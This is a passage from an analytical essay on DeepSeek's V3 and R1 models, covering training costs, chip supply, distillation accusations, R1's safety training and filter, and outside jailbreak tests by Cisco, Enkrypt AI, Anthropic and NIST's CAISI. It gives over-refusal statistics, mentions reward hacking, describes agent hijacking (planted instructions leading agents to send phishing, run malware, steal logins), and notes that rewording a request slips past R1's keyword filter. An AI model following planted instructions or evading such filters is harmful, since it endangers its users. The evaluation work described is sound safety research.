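If Sonnet cost $30 million, the formula predicts $3.75 million for V3, which is less than DeepSeek reported. Without Amodei's extra factor of 2, it predicts $7.5 million, which is more. The argument therefore depends on how much worse V3 was, which is hard to say. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the October 2024 version of Sonnet on the AIME mathematics competition, by 39.2% to 16.0%, but scored lower on fixing real software bugs, by 42.0% to 50.8%.

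Amodei's yearly factor of 4 is also a guess. His team had measured a factor of about 1.68 in 2020, but that covered only algorithms, and he thought progress had sped up since. Patel and colleagues cite estimates of a factor of 4 a year for algorithms alone, so his figure isn't unusual.

Amodei had reasons to play down what DeepSeek had done. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which many people thought R1 had discredited. He was in a position to know what Sonnet cost but declined to give the exact number, so readers cannot check his conclusion. Still, he praised V3's engineering and called the model "the real innovation". He thought R1 was much less interesting because it mostly repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

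Even under the assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek, that Sonnet cost $30 million to train and V3 matched its quality, V3 cost about a quarter less than expected from the trend. That saving is much smaller than the popular comparison suggests, and good engineering could easily account for it.

### How DeepSeek reduced the computing

The largest reduction came from the mixture of experts. In this design, each layer of the network contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), V3's router chooses eight of 256 experts. V3 also has shared experts, which process every token.

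A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is

*6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, training V3 would have needed 18 times as much computing. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would probably be better, so DeepSeek could have matched V3's quality with a smaller model of that kind. Mixtures of experts already existed, but Amodei credits DeepSeek with pushing the method further than anyone had before.

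The design works well only if the router spreads tokens fairly evenly across the experts. When it sends too many to the same experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually correct this by penalising the model during training for uneven choices, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method, which adds a number called a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the bias is lowered for overloaded experts and raised for underused ones.

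Suppose a router has to pick two of three experts, whose scores for a token are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. It would normally choose the first two. If the first expert is overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.25, its adjusted score is 0.35, and the router picks the second and third instead. The bias affects only this choice. The model weights the two experts' outputs by their original scores, so the second gets 0.5/0.9, or 56%, and the third gets 44%. DeepSeek also kept a conventional penalty but made it extremely small.

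V3 also needs less memory to generate text. A language model chooses each new token using two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It stores these in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with the length of the text and can take up much of a chip's memory. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, the model stores a much smaller set of numbers for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in the cache's size at about 93.3%, so the same memory can hold the cache for a text about 15 times as long.

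This technique mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it probably made R1 cheaper to train as well, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many answers. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million during its training, and DeepSeek capped each one at 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. DeepSeek also sped up the writing with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead so that it can draft a few at once and then check them together.

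Lower running costs helped DeepSeek charge little for R1, but Patel and colleagues thought the company was also selling at cost to win market share. They noted that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model released a month before R1, was considerably cheaper than R1.

Low-precision training reduced the cost of each calculation. Developers commonly store the numbers inside a model in 16 bits, but DeepSeek used 8 bits (a format called FP8) for most of V3's calculations, which makes them faster and saves memory. Rounding errors can build up at this precision, so DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately to prevent one very large number from making the rest less precise. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the error stayed below 0.25% when DeepSeek compared the method with 16-bit training on two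 smaller models. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that FP8 works for an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues say that leading American developers had already used it for some time, in which case it gave DeepSeek no advantage over them.

Finally, DeepSeek reduced the time its chips spent waiting for each other. The experts are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel between them. The H800 has a slower connection to other chips than the H100, the version Nvidia sells in America. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which has the chips work on one batch of data while another is in transit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that nearly all communication took place while the chips were computing.

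A developer could use every one of these techniques and still test its model for months.

### Where the chips came from

DeepSeek could do this only because it had thousands of advanced chips, which the United States had been trying to keep out of China since 2022. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls existed. Amodei explains that the later chips fell under different rules.

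| Chip | Patel and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek and High-Flyer | American rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | No controls when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | About 10,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 10,000 | Never allowed |
| H20 | The remaining 30,000 or so of the Hopper chips | Still allowed in January 2025 |

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first round of export controls. It calculates as fast as an H100 and differs only in its slower connections. DeepSeek probably received its H800s before the United States banned them in October 2023, and it reports using them for the final training runs of V3 and R1.

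The H100s are more contentious. Amodei wrote that if DeepSeek had any, somebody must have smuggled them, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with export controls. The dispute doesn't affect R1's published costs, because DeepSeek says it used only H800s for the final runs and A100s for the earlier experiments.

Buying chips early made R1 possible, but it does not explain the low figures in DeepSeek's papers, because DeepSeek priced every GPU-hour at $2 regardless of what it had paid for the chip. The early purchases weaken the popular story that a small company with hardly any hardware beat much larger rivals. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's chip supply was not much smaller than its American rivals', and that export controls were not the main reason for its innovations. The work on DualPipe suggests that the controls had some influence, because it addressed the slow connections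 between chips that were the H800's particular weakness.

### The distillation dispute

DeepSeek's critics offer another explanation for the low cost, saying the company copied from its rivals. A company that trains on the outputs of a better model can gain some of that model's abilities without paying for the research behind them. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

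According to Scientific American, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI's researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI, but they gave no evidence.

DeepSeek has answered the charge in *DeepSeek-R1*, saying that it added no synthetic data (text written by AI models) to the base model's training text, apart from OpenAI answers that happened to be on the web pages it used. It also told the paper's referees at *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

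These statements do not cover the roughly 200,000 general examples in R1's fine-tuning data. Those examples were not part of the base model's training text, and most were not examples of reasoning, so DeepSeek could have taken some of them from a rival without contradicting either statement. No published evidence shows that it did.

The charge that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI is less convincing for R1's reasoning, which made the model famous. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users, so DeepSeek could not have collected it through ordinary use. R1-Zero also learned to reason without any worked examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the paper's referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried to replicate R1, and their results suggested to him that DeepSeek's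 method was good enough without them.

American companies made more detailed accusations in 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic added that distillation is itself a legitimate technique and that AI companies routinely use it on their own models.

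The American government then took up the complaint. In April, the White House warned that distillation gives foreign companies American capabilities "at a fraction of the cost", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' approach. The agencies also said distillation had reduced the companies' research and computing costs, according to ExecutiveGov. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, TechRadar reports.

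The most recent accusations concern models newer than R1. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports anonymous claims that both Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on OpenAI's current flagship to train their latest models, but stresses that nobody has published the server logs, account records or training data that could establish this.

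Distillation may well have saved DeepSeek some money on R1, but the public evidence doesn't show how much, and it is weakest for the reasoning ability. The agencies say the distillation began in late 2024, when DeepSeek was finishing V3 and R1, so R1 could have benefited. But Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges covers three companies and doesn't measure what went into any one model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures don't show how large a part distillation played in China's AI sector as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in the matter, since they compete with the companies they accuse.

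If DeepSeek did copy, it gained by following a company that had already done the expensive work, and possibly by breaking that company's terms. Neither is the same as doing less safety work. The White House warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails, so a company that copies may end up with a less safe model than the original, but the company can still add its own safety training and test the result.

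### Whether leaving out safety work saved money

None of the savings that DeepSeek or outside analysts have documented came from leaving out safety work. The main comparison is between the cost of training V3, about $5.6 million, and the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tens of millions. Neither figure would normally include safety testers' salaries, so Anthropic could have tested Sonnet far more thoroughly than DeepSeek tested V3 without widening the gap.

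DeepSeek's cost breakdown also suggests that skimping on safety training would have saved little. DeepSeek spent about 95% of the $5.86 million on the base model, before the stage at which developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests. R1's safety training was part of a stage that cost $82,000, so repeating that whole stage would have added only 1.4% to the total.

DeepSeek could still have saved money on staff. Patel and colleagues estimate that it had about 150 employees in total. If a more careful DeepSeek had employed 20 more people to test its models, at $300,000 a year each, they would have cost $6 million a year. That is slightly more than the $5.86 million for the final training runs, but less than 0.4% of the estimated $1.6 billion for servers. The headline training cost of about $6 million therefore makes safety work look far less affordable than it was for a company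 with DeepSeek's resources.

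## What safety work DeepSeek did and what it published

DeepSeek could have afforded more safety work than its headline training cost suggests. It is harder to establish how much it did, because the company disclosed very little when it released R1 and the first version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. It disclosed much more that September, when *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version to which DeepSeek had added an ethics statement and a long safety report.

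### The January paper

The January paper has two short passages on safety. One describes the last stage of training, in which DeepSeek tried to improve the model's "helpfulness and harmlessness". The company checked everything R1 wrote for harm, including its chain of thought. It gave no details of the training data or what it counted as harmful.

The other passage explains why R1 scored lower than the older chat model DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese. R1 got 63.7% and V3 got 68.0%. DeepSeek blamed its safety training, which had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and claimed that R1 would have scored over 70% without it. So DeepSeek did train R1 for safety before the release, and the training changed how the model answered.

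It's odd that safety training should affect results on a test of general knowledge. Perhaps DeepSeek taught R1 to avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but it didn't publish the questions that R1 refused. The matching passage in the September version omits the explanation about safety training.

The January paper contains no safety test results or description of a filter. Its closing list of weaknesses that DeepSeek planned to work on includes mixing languages and sensitivity to the wording of prompts, but not safety.

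### What changed in peer review

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to the referees' comments. It might not have published them otherwise. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, welcomed the review as a precedent. He said that unless companies share this much, it is "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

DeepSeek's exchanges with the referees are also public, probably because DeepSeek chose to publish them. Nature (2025) began publishing such exchanges automatically only for papers submitted from 16 June 2025. Before that, authors decided. DeepSeek's paper appeared in mid-September, so it was almost certainly submitted before June.

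Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. That is a real distinction, but the review came almost eight months after DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. If a referee had found a serious danger, DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

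DeepSeek ran some of the tests after R1's release. It took four of its six sets of public benchmark scores from HELM, an independent test site, in April 2025. It also compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February. DeepSeek built its own test questions to monitor the safety of its models. It may have used them on R1 before the launch, but it has not published any results from that time.

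In the ethics statement, DeepSeek admits that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. DeepSeek also warns that anyone can weaken a downloadable model's safeguards by training it further. It rates R1's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in May 2024.

In a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, an AI governance researcher has criticised the revised paper. In a post about the commentary, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, the researcher calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it is all static, whereas malicious users will look for new ways to attack the model. The researcher also criticises DeepSeek for not discussing who is responsible when R1 produces something harmful.

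### How DeepSeek trained R1 for safety

The revised paper explains the safety training that the January version only mentioned. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers and labelled each answer safe or unsafe according to its own guidelines. It used this data to train a reward model that scores new answers for safety. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on fewer examples, 66,000 pairs of answers.

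The two reward models learn in different ways. The helpfulness model sees two answers to the same question and learns which is better. In the usual method, which DeepSeek's description fits, training reduces the loss

*−log σ(r₁ − r₂)*

where *r₁* is the score of the better answer, *r₂* is the score of the worse one, and *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*. Only the difference between the scores matters. The safety model sees one answer at a time. The usual loss is then *−log σ(r)* for a safe answer and *−log(1 − σ(r))* for an unsafe one, which pushes the scores of safe answers up and those of unsafe answers down.

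Suppose a user asks for a poison recipe, and one answer gives all of it while another leaves out a step. A model that compares pairs would learn that the second answer is better, though it's still dangerous, while a model that judges each answer separately would learn that both are unsafe.

DeepSeek used the safety reward model in the last stage of reinforcement learning, with 12,000 questions about harmlessness. It scored the answer to each general question for either safety or helpfulness, so an answer to a safety question got no extra reward for being helpful.

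R1 probably wasn't trained on all 12,000 safety questions. DeepSeek included general questions only in the last 400 steps of training. If each step still had 32 questions, as in the earlier stage, there was room for 12,800 questions (400 × 32), and these also had to cover mathematics, programming and ordinary requests. DeepSeek kept this phase short to limit reward hacking, but the example it documents involves the helpfulness model, so more training on safety alone might not have caused the same problem.

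DeepSeek also says it uses filters to remove hate speech, pornography and violence from its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores how much the company discloses, quotes this statement. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for naming the methods and their purpose, but not for explaining how they work. The report's first fifteen questions all concern training data, and DeepSeek earned a point on only four of them.

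Seven of the models DeepSeek released in January did not go through its reinforcement learning for safety. One was R1-Zero, whose weights DeepSeek published along with R1's. The other six were smaller distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning from DeepSeek. They learned from the same 800,000 examples as R1, and DeepSeek had produced those examples before the stage that used the safety reward model. Some of the examples may have included careful answers from DeepSeek-V3. One of the six started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and the other five started from base models. The safety report has no results for any of the seven.

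### The risk control system

DeepSeek filters its own online service with a risk control system. After each exchange, the service compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. DeepSeek-V3 lists any standards the answer breaks, and the service then decides whether to retract the answer.

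The prompt, which DeepSeek published in full, forbids advice on making weapons or drugs, on hacking and on self-harm. It also warns DeepSeek-V3 that users may try jailbreaks and that a disclaimer doesn't make a harmful answer acceptable. Other standards cover politics and public order. Answers must comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", must not glorify "counter-mainstream culture", and must not teach users how to get around network restrictions.

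This design uses little compute because the service runs DeepSeek-V3 only on exchanges that match a keyword. But the service checks for keywords in the user's question, not in R1's answer, so it never runs DeepSeek-V3 on a harmful request that avoids every word on the list.

DeepSeek probably had some kind of filter at launch. In January 2025, users of its app saw answers about politically sensitive subjects disappear after R1 had started writing them. DeepSeek advises developers who run their own copies of R1 to build a similar filter. It published a prompt they can start from, but not the keyword list.

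### DeepSeek's own test results

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter. For other companies' models, it reports only the combined effect of the model and any filter around it. The table gives the main results as percentages. A higher score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, means a safer model. The other columns come from DeepSeek's own questions, first asked plainly and then with a jailbreak added.

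| System | HarmBench safety score | Unsafe, plain | Refused, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 35.0 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 89.3 | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 67.0 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.0 | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
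| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 83.0 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

R1 was about as safe as o1 on these tests when the filter was on, but without it R1 did worse than every other system in the table, including DeepSeek's earlier model.

DeepSeek blamed R1's low HarmBench score on copyright questions. For example, R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, which HarmBench counts as unsafe. But copyright can explain only part of the result. HarmBench has 400 text questions, and 100 of them concern copyright. If DeepSeek used the full set, R1's score of 35% means that it answered 140 questions safely and 260 unsafely. Even if it failed every copyright question, it gave unsafe answers to 160 of the other 300, or 53%.

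R1's visible reasoning accounts for a larger part of the gap. When DeepSeek hid the chain of thought and judged only the final answer, R1's score without the filter rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. R1 often wrote harmful material while reasoning and then left it out of its answer, even though its safety training had covered both. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users, so it is fairer to compare o1 with R1 when R1's reasoning is also hidden. With its reasoning hidden and the filter on, R1 scored 96.3%, above o1's 84.0%.

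The models score about the same on the other five public tests, where R1 averages 96.1% and o1 averages 95.6%. These tests cover areas like social bias and simple dangerous requests, which most recent models handle well.

DeepSeek's own test set contains 1,120 questions. DeepSeek staff wrote 20 in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. On this set, the filter reduced R1's rate of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, mostly by refusing more questions. The share of answers that were both safe and informative fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. For o1, that share was 40.6%, because it refused half the questions.

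DeepSeek concluded that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about crime. That is true only of the online service, which has a filter and gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of the questions. Without the filter, as in the version people download, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest rate in DeepSeek's comparison.

Jailbreaks increased unsafe answers the most. DeepSeek wrote 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to its questions. With these, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, up from 25.2%. An outside study, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), also reports "significant safety deficiencies" in DeepSeek's models.

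According to DeepSeek, open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because downloaded copies have no filter. But Qwen2.5, another downloadable model, gave unsafe answers only 29.7% of the time, close to GPT-4o and Claude. Unless DeepSeek tested Qwen2.5 through a service that had its own filter, R1's weakness came from how DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek-V3 without the filter was also far more resistant to jailbreaks than R1, although both were trained from the same base model.

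The filter cut the unsafe rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, lower than the rate for plain questions. The jailbreak templates probably added more words from the keyword list, so DeepSeek-V3 reviewed more of the answers. The test was also easy for the filter because the prompts still contained the original question and its keywords. An attacker who reworded the question might get past the filter more often.

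DeepSeek then translated its questions into 50 languages, which gave 9,330 in all. It awarded 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, so that

*score = % safe + 0.8 × % refused*

R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with the filter, against 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This scoring favors filters, because a system that refused every question would get 80%, more than R1 alone. By the same formula, R1's English and Chinese results come to 69.2 + 0.8 × 5.6 = 73.7%. R1 was about as safe in other languages as in English and Chinese, which supports DeepSeek's claim that it has no obvious weak language.

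### Comparison with OpenAI's o1 System Card

OpenAI published the *o1 System Card* on 5 December 2024, the day it released the full version of o1.

| Item | OpenAI on o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek on R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek on R1, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | Results | None | Results |
| Jailbreaks | Results | None | Results |
| Social bias | Results | None | Results |
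| Languages | General knowledge in 14 | None on safety | Safety in 50 |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Medium risk | None | None |
| Help with cyber attacks | Low risk | None | None |
| Acting autonomously | Low risk | None | None |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Rule for withholding a model | Yes | None | None |

By September, DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI on harmful requests, jailbreaks and bias, and had gone further on languages. It also published the wording of its filter's instructions, which OpenAI's document doesn't include.

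The main omission from both versions of DeepSeek's paper is a dangerous-capability evaluation. DeepSeek's own test set includes questions about weapons and hacking, but it measures whether a judge considers R1's answers unsafe, not whether they would help someone do harm. A model that passes by refusing every question about explosives may still contain a lot of information about them, and an answer judged unsafe may get the chemistry wrong.

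OpenAI tested for such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for severe risks. At the time, the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if OpenAI rated its risk as medium or lower with safeguards in place. METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes also examined o1 before its release. DeepSeek reports no outside testing before R1's release and no result that would have made it withhold the model.

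OpenAI's process also had weaknesses. The company set the thresholds and graded its own model, and it ran the dangerous-capability evaluations on a near-final version of o1 rather than the one it released.

Neither version of DeepSeek's paper argues that R1 was unlikely to be more dangerous than o1. DeepSeek could have supported that argument by noting that R1 scored slightly lower in graduate-level science and that OpenAI had already published o1's ratings. But the argument would be weaker for R1, because OpenAI rated o1 assuming safeguards that OpenAI controls, while anyone can retrain R1 to stop refusing. DeepSeek acknowledges that danger in its ethics statement, but its safety report doesn't test how easily further training removes R1's safeguards.

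### Chinese rules and DeepSeek's promises

Chinese law required DeepSeek to take some precautions that OpenAI could skip. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent content that threatens national security, promotes terrorism or discrimination, or conflicts with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

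A technical standard from February 2024 makes these duties more specific. A provider should have a list of at least 10,000 keywords, at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is tested on from that last group. To discourage excessive caution, it should refuse no more than 5% of the questions in a separate set that it ought to answer.

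DeepSeek's filter has a keyword list and a standard about local policies, which suggests the company had to meet such requirements. A provider can meet them without publishing its test results, so DeepSeek probably tested its chatbot's content at some point before R1's release and never reported doing so. It may not have repeated the tests for R1.

These rules are a kind of caution, and Meyer was right that Chinese developers worked under legal constraints. But the rules mostly concern what a service shows to the Chinese public. They did not require DeepSeek to find out whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon, and they put few limits on what a person abroad could do with the downloaded weights.

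In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Among other things, they promised to test their models with simulated attacks and to be more open about their safety practices. In its January paper, DeepSeek did little to keep the promise of openness.

DeepSeek did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

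### Whether DeepSeek was less cautious

DeepSeek's record differs across the five kinds of safety work.

| Kind of safety work | DeepSeek's record on R1 |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Done, with few details before September 2025 |
| Testing before release | Content tests possibly done but not reported; no sign of dangerous-capability evaluations |
| System card | Skipped at launch, with a partial equivalent in September 2025 |
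| Filter on the service | Done, but not described until September 2025 |
| Restrictions on release | Skipped |

DeepSeek was clearly less cautious than OpenAI about testing for dangerous capabilities, publishing the results and controlling who could have the model. The first of the four conditions therefore holds for those kinds of safety work, but not for the online service, where R1 with its filter gave unsafe answers about as rarely as o1.

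The comparison with OpenAI also exaggerates how unusual DeepSeek was, because other companies published their weights too, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5 in September 2024. R1 still looks less safe than Qwen2.5, which gave about half as many unsafe answers to DeepSeek's plain questions. The fault here was in DeepSeek's safety training, which was not good enough to protect R1 without its filter.

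## What outside tests of R1's safeguards found

Outsiders began testing R1's safeguards months before DeepSeek published its own results. They included security companies, a rival developer, the American government and university researchers. They agreed that R1 was easy to misuse, but they reported very different attack success rates, and several testers stood to gain if R1 did badly.

### Cisco's test of 50 requests

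The best-known test came at the end of January 2025 from Cisco, an American networking and security company, and the University of Pennsylvania. Cisco randomly chose 50 of the 400 requests in HarmBench and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 0 to make the results reproducible. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

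R1 complied with all 50 requests. Cisco ran the same test on several other models. The last column below gives the probable range of each model's true rate.

| Model | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 | 100 | 92.9–100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96 | 86.3–99.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86 | 73.3–94.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36 | 22.9–50.8 |
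| o1-preview | 13 | 26 | 14.6–40.3 |

R1's interval is easy to work out. If Cisco's program could jailbreak R1 on a share *p* of all such requests, the chance that it would succeed on 50 random ones is *p⁵⁰*. The usual 95% interval leaves out any value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 2.5%. The lowest value that stays in is

*p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929*

so the true rate was probably between about 93% and 100%. This allows only for luck in the choice of requests. A different set of harmful requests or a weaker attack could give a much lower rate.

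Llama 3.1's 96% attack success rate matters most for judging DeepSeek, because Llama also has open weights and Meta documented it far better than DeepSeek documented R1. Meta's technical report covered safety training at length, along with tests of whether the model would help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Yet Llama resisted only two more requests than R1 in Cisco's test, a difference too small to show that either model was more vulnerable. If the two were equally vulnerable and two of the 100 attacks failed, both failures would be on the same model about half the time.

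OpenAI published system cards for both GPT-4o and o1-preview, but Cisco jailbroke GPT-4o more than three times as often as o1-preview. So a developer's documentation is a poor guide to how well its model resists jailbreaks. R1 was clearly weaker than o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals are far from its own, but it was not the only model that did badly.

Cisco counted "an affirmative answer" from the model as a jailbreak. It did not report whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone do harm.

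In the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) presented Cisco's result as a finding about DeepSeek's chatbot. But Cisco set the temperature, which chatbot users can't do, so it must have reached R1 another way. Cisco probably tested R1 without DeepSeek's filter, since the filter stopped nearly all jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own tests.

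Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI Defense, a product that uses a similar testing method, and its post advises companies to use third-party guardrails.

### Enkrypt AI and Anthropic

Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails for AI models, reported soon afterwards that 45% of its harmful-content tests got past R1's safeguards. According to the headline of an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful content. If both figures describe the same tests, o1's rate was about 4%.

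The article overstates the danger of one example when it calls R1's detailed explanation of how mustard gas reacts with DNA "a clear biosecurity threat". Toxicology textbooks explain this too, and knowing how the gas damages cells doesn't tell anyone how to make it. A test that counts such answers as failures will exaggerate how dangerous a model is.

In February 2025, Amodei told the podcast *ChinaTalk* that Anthropic had tested whether models would give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or through a search engine. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other model the company had tested, and that nothing blocked it from answering. He did not think current models were truly dangerous in this way yet, but he expected them to become so.

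Anthropic's testing was the closest thing to a dangerous-capability evaluation of R1 that anyone described at the time. It is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic did not publish the questions, the scores or the number of tests. Amodei was judging a competitor, as he was when he estimated training costs, so his account is plausible but weak evidence on its own.

### The American government's evaluation

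The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American government's standards institute. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, the May update R1-0528 and a newer model called V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

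| Test | DeepSeek model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | Answered 94%, against 8% for American models |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more |
| Cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | V3.1 | One American model cost 35% less |

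An agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. In a hijacking attack, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. Hijacking harms the agent's own users, so a business has a more direct reason to worry about it than about jailbreaks, which let users misuse a model.

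R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 presumably did no better. Press accounts give slightly different jailbreak figures. TechRepublic, for example, reports that DeepSeek's models complied in 95–100% of tests and American models in 5–12%. These may be ranges across several models or kinds of request, and the conclusion is the same.

The results on performance and price are weak evidence of R1's position in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, more than six months after R1. The price comparison was between V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), so it did not involve R1. CAISI paired the two because they performed at a similar level. It acknowledges the limits of this comparison in the full report, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security,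 Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

Timing affects the safety results too. American developers had several months to improve their safeguards between the release of R1 and the release of the models CAISI chose. A comparison with the American models available in January would probably have shown a smaller gap, since Cisco jailbroke GPT-4o on 86% of requests.

One of the American models, gpt-oss, is a useful comparison because OpenAI had released its weights. If the 8% average includes gpt-oss, a model with open weights can resist common jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's did, at least until somebody retrains it.

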